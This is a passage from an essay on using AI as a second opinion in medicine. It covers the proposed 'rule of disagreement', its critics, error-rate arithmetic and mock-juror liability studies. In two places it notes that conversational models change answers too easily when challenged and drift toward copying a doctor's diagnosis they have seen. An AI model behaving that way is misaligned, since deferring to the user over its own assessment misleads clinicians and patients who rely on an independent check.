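A different kind of advice might give a doctor a reason to look again even when the AI agrees with her. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account of the skin study for MIT, describes a system that asks for the doctor's hypothesis first and then suggests other conditions to consider. Everett and colleagues' model similarly listed five diagnoses where the physicians gave three, so even a list that repeated all of theirs added two more. Xu and colleagues didn't test such a system. It would help only if the correct diagnosis was among the alternatives and the doctor took them seriously. It would also prompt her to consider, and perhaps test for, many diseases that her patients don't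 have.

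## A proposed rule: ask another doctor only when the AI disagrees

Even if a doctor and an AI each record an answer without seeing the other's, a hospital still has to decide what to do with the two answers. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose using the AI as the second opinion. Under their "rule of disagreement", an AI diagnosis that departs significantly from the doctor's initial one "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". If the AI agrees, the rule requires nothing more.

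### Why a match would be enough

Kempt and Nagel start from how doctors already consult each other. A patient may ask for a second opinion because she distrusts the first, or a doctor may ask because he is unsure. Sometimes an institution requires one, as in German breast cancer screening, where a second expert automatically checks the first expert's assessment. Kempt and Nagel treat the two doctors as peers whose views deserve equal weight. If the doctors disagree, the one in charge has to justify the final diagnosis, and the two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence.

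An AI can't take part in such an exchange, they argue. Software may show which features influenced its output, but the doctor has to interpret those features as reasons, and her arguments won't change the output. (They wrote before conversational models became common, and those models have the opposite fault of changing their answers too easily when challenged.) An AI can't take responsibility either. So a doctor who disagrees with it must either accept a diagnosis she can't explain or reject one without being able to show what is wrong with it. A colleague can discuss the case with her and share responsibility for the result.

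When the AI agrees, the doctor still has her own reasons for the diagnosis and can explain them to the patient. The AI's answer only adds supporting evidence, as a test result would, and saves a colleague's time. Kempt and Nagel think a doctor in this position has "no reason to assume they could be mistaken".

They concede that the rule loses some of the AI's speed, because the doctor must always diagnose first. They would drop the rule where no doctor is available. In a blog post about the paper, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they worry that doctors will look at the AI's answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. To prevent this, they suggest relying on professional ethics and on software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

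### Does agreement need justifying too?

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement between a doctor and an AI needs as much justification as disagreement. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they discover this only by comparing their reasoning. A doctor can't compare reasoning with an opaque AI, whether or not it agrees with her. So if disagreement requires a second human opinion, agreement does too.

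Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this as a call to consult another doctor every time. But Jongsma and Sand also point out that this would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI, and they consider that a strong reason to reject the rule altogether. They would rather make AI easier to understand and train doctors to monitor its accuracy.

They are right that a doctor still needs reasons when the AI agrees, but that doesn't mean a colleague should spend as much time on matches as on conflicts. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, a conflict means that either the doctor or the AI is wrong. In the example where the doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the doctor is wrong in 18 of 26 conflicts but only 2 of 74 matches.

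### The errors nobody checks

In *AI and XAI second opinion*, Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the rule provides no check on false confirmation. They call the rule "clinically hazardous" and predict many avoidable errors.

Their simulation multiplies the doctor's error rate by the AI's, as Rosenbacke's thesis does, so it assumes the errors are independent. It also assumes that doctors never notice a shared error and that any two wrong answers match, which is guaranteed only when there are two possible diagnoses. On these assumptions, false confirmation affects 25% of cases if the doctor and the AI are each right half the time, 4% if each is right 80% of the time, and 0.01% if each is right 99% of the time.

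The reviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite don't support the upper end of their 5% to 30% range for false confirmations. Those reviews put accuracy between 55% and 99% for AI and between 53% and 99% for physicians. Multiplying the error rates at the bottom of both ranges gives only 21%. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the rule is probably adequate when the AI is more than 95% accurate, since false confirmations would then stay below 3%, though overlapping errors could push the rate towards 5%.

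Whether these errors are "avoidable" depends on what the rule replaces. A doctor who would otherwise have worked alone would have made the same mistakes without the AI. For her, the rule adds a second opinion when she and the AI disagree and takes nothing away, unless the AI's agreement stops her from ordering a test she would otherwise have ordered. In a screening programme where two doctors already read every image, the rule would remove the second doctor whenever the first agrees with the AI, so some errors that the second doctor now catches would get through. The objection is much stronger there, although Kempt and Nagel present breast screening as a good place for the rule.

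### What a colleague's time buys

With the 80% doctor and the 90% AI, 26 cases in 100 go to a colleague under this rule. Suppose the colleague is also right 80% of the time, makes independent errors and has the final say. She gets about 21 of the 26 right, which brings final accuracy to 92.8%. That is far better than the doctor's 80% alone, but only 2.8 points better than accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement, so each additional correct diagnosis requires about nine readings by a colleague.

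Asking a colleague is better than deferring to the AI only if the colleague is right about disputed cases more often than the AI is. In the melanoma counts, the AI was right in 71% of its disagreements with clinicians, while unaided clinicians were right about only 66% of all moles. A typical colleague might well have settled those disputes less accurately than the AI. Kempt and Nagel could answer that somebody must take responsibility for the diagnosis, but the patient may then get a less accurate one.

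Sending the 74 matches to the colleague as well would achieve much less. She would disagree with the shared answer in 16 of them and be right in only one or two. A majority vote would never change the diagnosis, because the first doctor and the AI would outvote her. Her disagreement would help only if it led to a further test or a discussion, and about nine times in ten the answer being challenged would be correct.

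These figures depend heavily on how often the doctor and the AI misdiagnose the same patients. The table below compares independent errors with the case where the AI errs only on patients the doctor also misdiagnoses. The doctor makes 20 errors per 100 patients in both cases. For the third row, the "riskiest" fifth of matches is assumed to contain half of the shared errors.

| Cases a colleague reads | Readings, independent errors | Doctor's errors among them | Readings, overlapping errors | Doctor's errors among them |
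|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts only | 26 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Conflicts and a random tenth of matches | 33 | 18.2 | 19 | 11 |
| Conflicts and the riskiest fifth of matches | 41 | 19 | 28 | 15 |
| Every case | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

The rule creates the least work for colleagues when it misses the most errors. When the AI's errors overlap with the doctor's, colleagues read only 10 cases instead of 26, but half of the doctor's errors go unchecked. A manager might take the lighter workload as a sign that the AI is working well. If the AI copied the doctor's answer every time, colleagues would read no cases and catch no errors.

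A language model that has read the doctor's diagnosis moves some way towards that extreme. So the software must wait for her diagnosis, as Kempt and Nagel suggest, and also keep it from the model.

The rule also needs a definition of disagreement. This is easy when the choice is between "melanoma" and "harmless", but not when it is a dose or a treatment plan. In the experiment with 228 critical care physicians, unaided physicians chose the AI's exact plan in 8% of decisions. If every other choice counted as disagreement, doctors would have to refer 92% of cases, often to a colleague who would choose yet another plan. Counting only larger differences would save time, but more errors would go unchecked when the AI's plan was close to the doctor's.

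### Checking some of the matches

A hospital could keep the rule and also check a random sample of cases where the doctor and the AI agree. Checking a tenth of these cases would find at most about a tenth of the shared errors, so random checks are a poor way to catch errors in individual patients, but they let the hospital estimate how many shared errors there are. Establishing the correct diagnosis in 200 randomly chosen cases of agreement would reveal, on average, about 5 errors if the doctor's and the AI's mistakes were independent, and about 22 if they overlapped as in the table.

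A colleague's opinion alone wouldn't reveal this difference. An independent colleague who is right 80% of the time would dispute about 43 of the 200 matches in the first case and 53 in the second. If she tended to make the same mistakes, she would dispute fewer of the wrong matches. The hospital would need laboratory results or later follow-up, which could come after treatment without delaying care.

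Checks based on risk aim to help the patient in front of the doctor. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend seeking a second human opinion for conflicts and matches alike, depending on how uncertain the diagnosis is, how much is at stake and whether the patient wants one. They give no thresholds, but a simple calculation shows how one might work:

benefit of a check = chance the shared answer is wrong × chance the colleague corrects it × cost of the error

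Assume that a colleague's time is worth $10, as the chest X-ray researchers valued a radiologist's, and that she corrects 80% of the shared errors she sees. If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, checking a case where they agree is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than about $460. If their errors overlap, the threshold falls to about $110. Both figures are too low because they leave out the time and tests spent when the colleague wrongly challenges a correct diagnosis. The cost of a missed melanoma is still far above either threshold, but the cost of a mislabelled mild rash may be below both.

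The stakes also depend on which answer the doctor and the AI share. No laboratory examines a mole that both call harmless, so a mistake there is more likely to be missed. Checks should concentrate on these moles, particularly those that have changed or belong to patients with a worrying history.

The doctor's uncertainty is harder to use, because the AI's agreement may make her feel surer. The software should therefore record her confidence before it shows the AI's answer. It could also use the AI's confidence. Kempt and Nagel say that a matching answer needs no discussion if it comes with "a sufficiently high confidence level", but their formal rule omits this condition. Including it would send some of the doubtful matches to a colleague, but it would not help with errors that the doctor and the AI both make with high confidence.

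Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest on-screen reminders that an AI's confirmation can be wrong. They know of no test of such reminders but think it implausible that a reminder could do harm. I am less sure, because a reminder would appear in about three-quarters of the cases in the main example, nearly always beside a correct diagnosis, and doctors would probably soon start clicking past it.

### A conflict over treatment

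In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) question the assumption that when a clinician and an AI disagree, one side has to prevail. They criticise three general policies: deferring to the AI, overruling it and asking a second doctor. They argue that all three treat disagreement as something to eliminate and agreement as unproblematic.

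Their invented example is a patient aged 75 with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The evidence on treating such small clots is mixed, and the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. The AI uses the scan and results from similar patients, while Dr Parker has also seen and spoken to the patient.

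Pozzi and colleagues see several possible sources for such a conflict. The doctor and the AI may be using different evidence, or weighting the same evidence differently. Their recommendations may also guard against different harms, one a dangerous clot and the other a serious bleed. Each source calls for a different response, such as repeating a test, asking the patient what matters most to her, or adjusting the plan. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had first proposed.

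They add that a second doctor could delay urgent treatment, or recommend a third option and leave Dr Parker with more disagreement than before. The worry about delay is reasonable for emergencies but less convincing for a stable patient whose doctor plans to wait and watch. A third option could still help if it comes with reasons Dr Parker had overlooked. The short course is a compromise and needs as much justification as the other plans.

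Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover every kind of disagreement. Their case is strong for treatment decisions, where a doctor and an AI can differ without either being wrong, but weaker for diagnoses with a definite answer. They argue that responding differently to agreement and disagreement is unwarranted unless one already knows who is right, but a hospital needs to know only that errors are more common when the doctor and the AI disagree. Doctors left to their own discretion also tend not to examine cases where the AI agrees with them, so a minimum requirement could still be useful if it allowed them to do more.

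### What mock jurors thought

Doctors who follow the rule must be willing to record a disagreement with the AI, and legal risk may discourage them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported on research suggesting that such doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice case. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

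According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung abnormality, which turned out to be cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the shares who sided with the patient:

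| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the case involved no AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too, and how often its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had found what the radiologist missed than when both had missed it, by 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When both had missed it, jurors were not significantly less likely to side with the patient than when no AI was used, unless they also learned how often such results are wrong.

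The radiologist was wrong in every version of the experiment. The results therefore show that jurors judge a missed abnormality more harshly when an AI had flagged it, but they don't show that jurors punish doctors for overruling an AI that is wrong. A doctor who correctly overruled an AI would rarely end up in court over it, because the patient would have come to no harm. The participants also received much less detail than a real jury would.

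In an earlier American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice, which recommended standard or non-standard care, and the patient was then harmed. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the American evidence shows that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. The German physicians in that newer trial made no such distinction when the advice was non-standard, so the danger may be smaller where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries.

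### How the law could weaken the rule

Suppose an AI flags a brain bleed and the radiologist is fairly sure that it has mistaken an artefact for blood. If she overrules it and is wrong, she faces a less sympathetic jury. If she orders another scan, the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine. Radiologists are under pressure to go along with the AI's positive findings, whether or not they are right. The experiment provides less evidence of pressure in the opposite case, where the AI labels the scan normal and the doctor suspects a bleed.

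Doctors may feel this pressure even where nobody has measured it. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes British research in which clinicians held simulated consultations with actors playing patients. Both groups worried about disagreements between clinician and AI, and both expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing blame for decisions made by developers and hospitals.

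*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians from some of that blame when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Depending on its wording, such a law might protect a doctor who followed wrong AI advice but not one who overruled correct advice, which would give doctors another reason to agree with the AI.

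Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may reduce the pressure. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Reading twice takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). Neither experiment tested whether a colleague's support would protect a doctor further.

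The rule also depends on recording the doctor's diagnosis before she sees the AI's. It refers to her *initial* diagnosis, so switching to the AI's answer should still trigger a referral. If the software lets her overwrite her first answer without saving it, she can avoid both the referral and the legal risk of being the only one to disagree with the AI. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she switches whenever they disagree, her accuracy falls to 70%, and the record shows complete agreement. If the software locks her first answer and an equally accurate, independent colleague decides the cases where she and the AI disagree, accuracy rises to about 86%.
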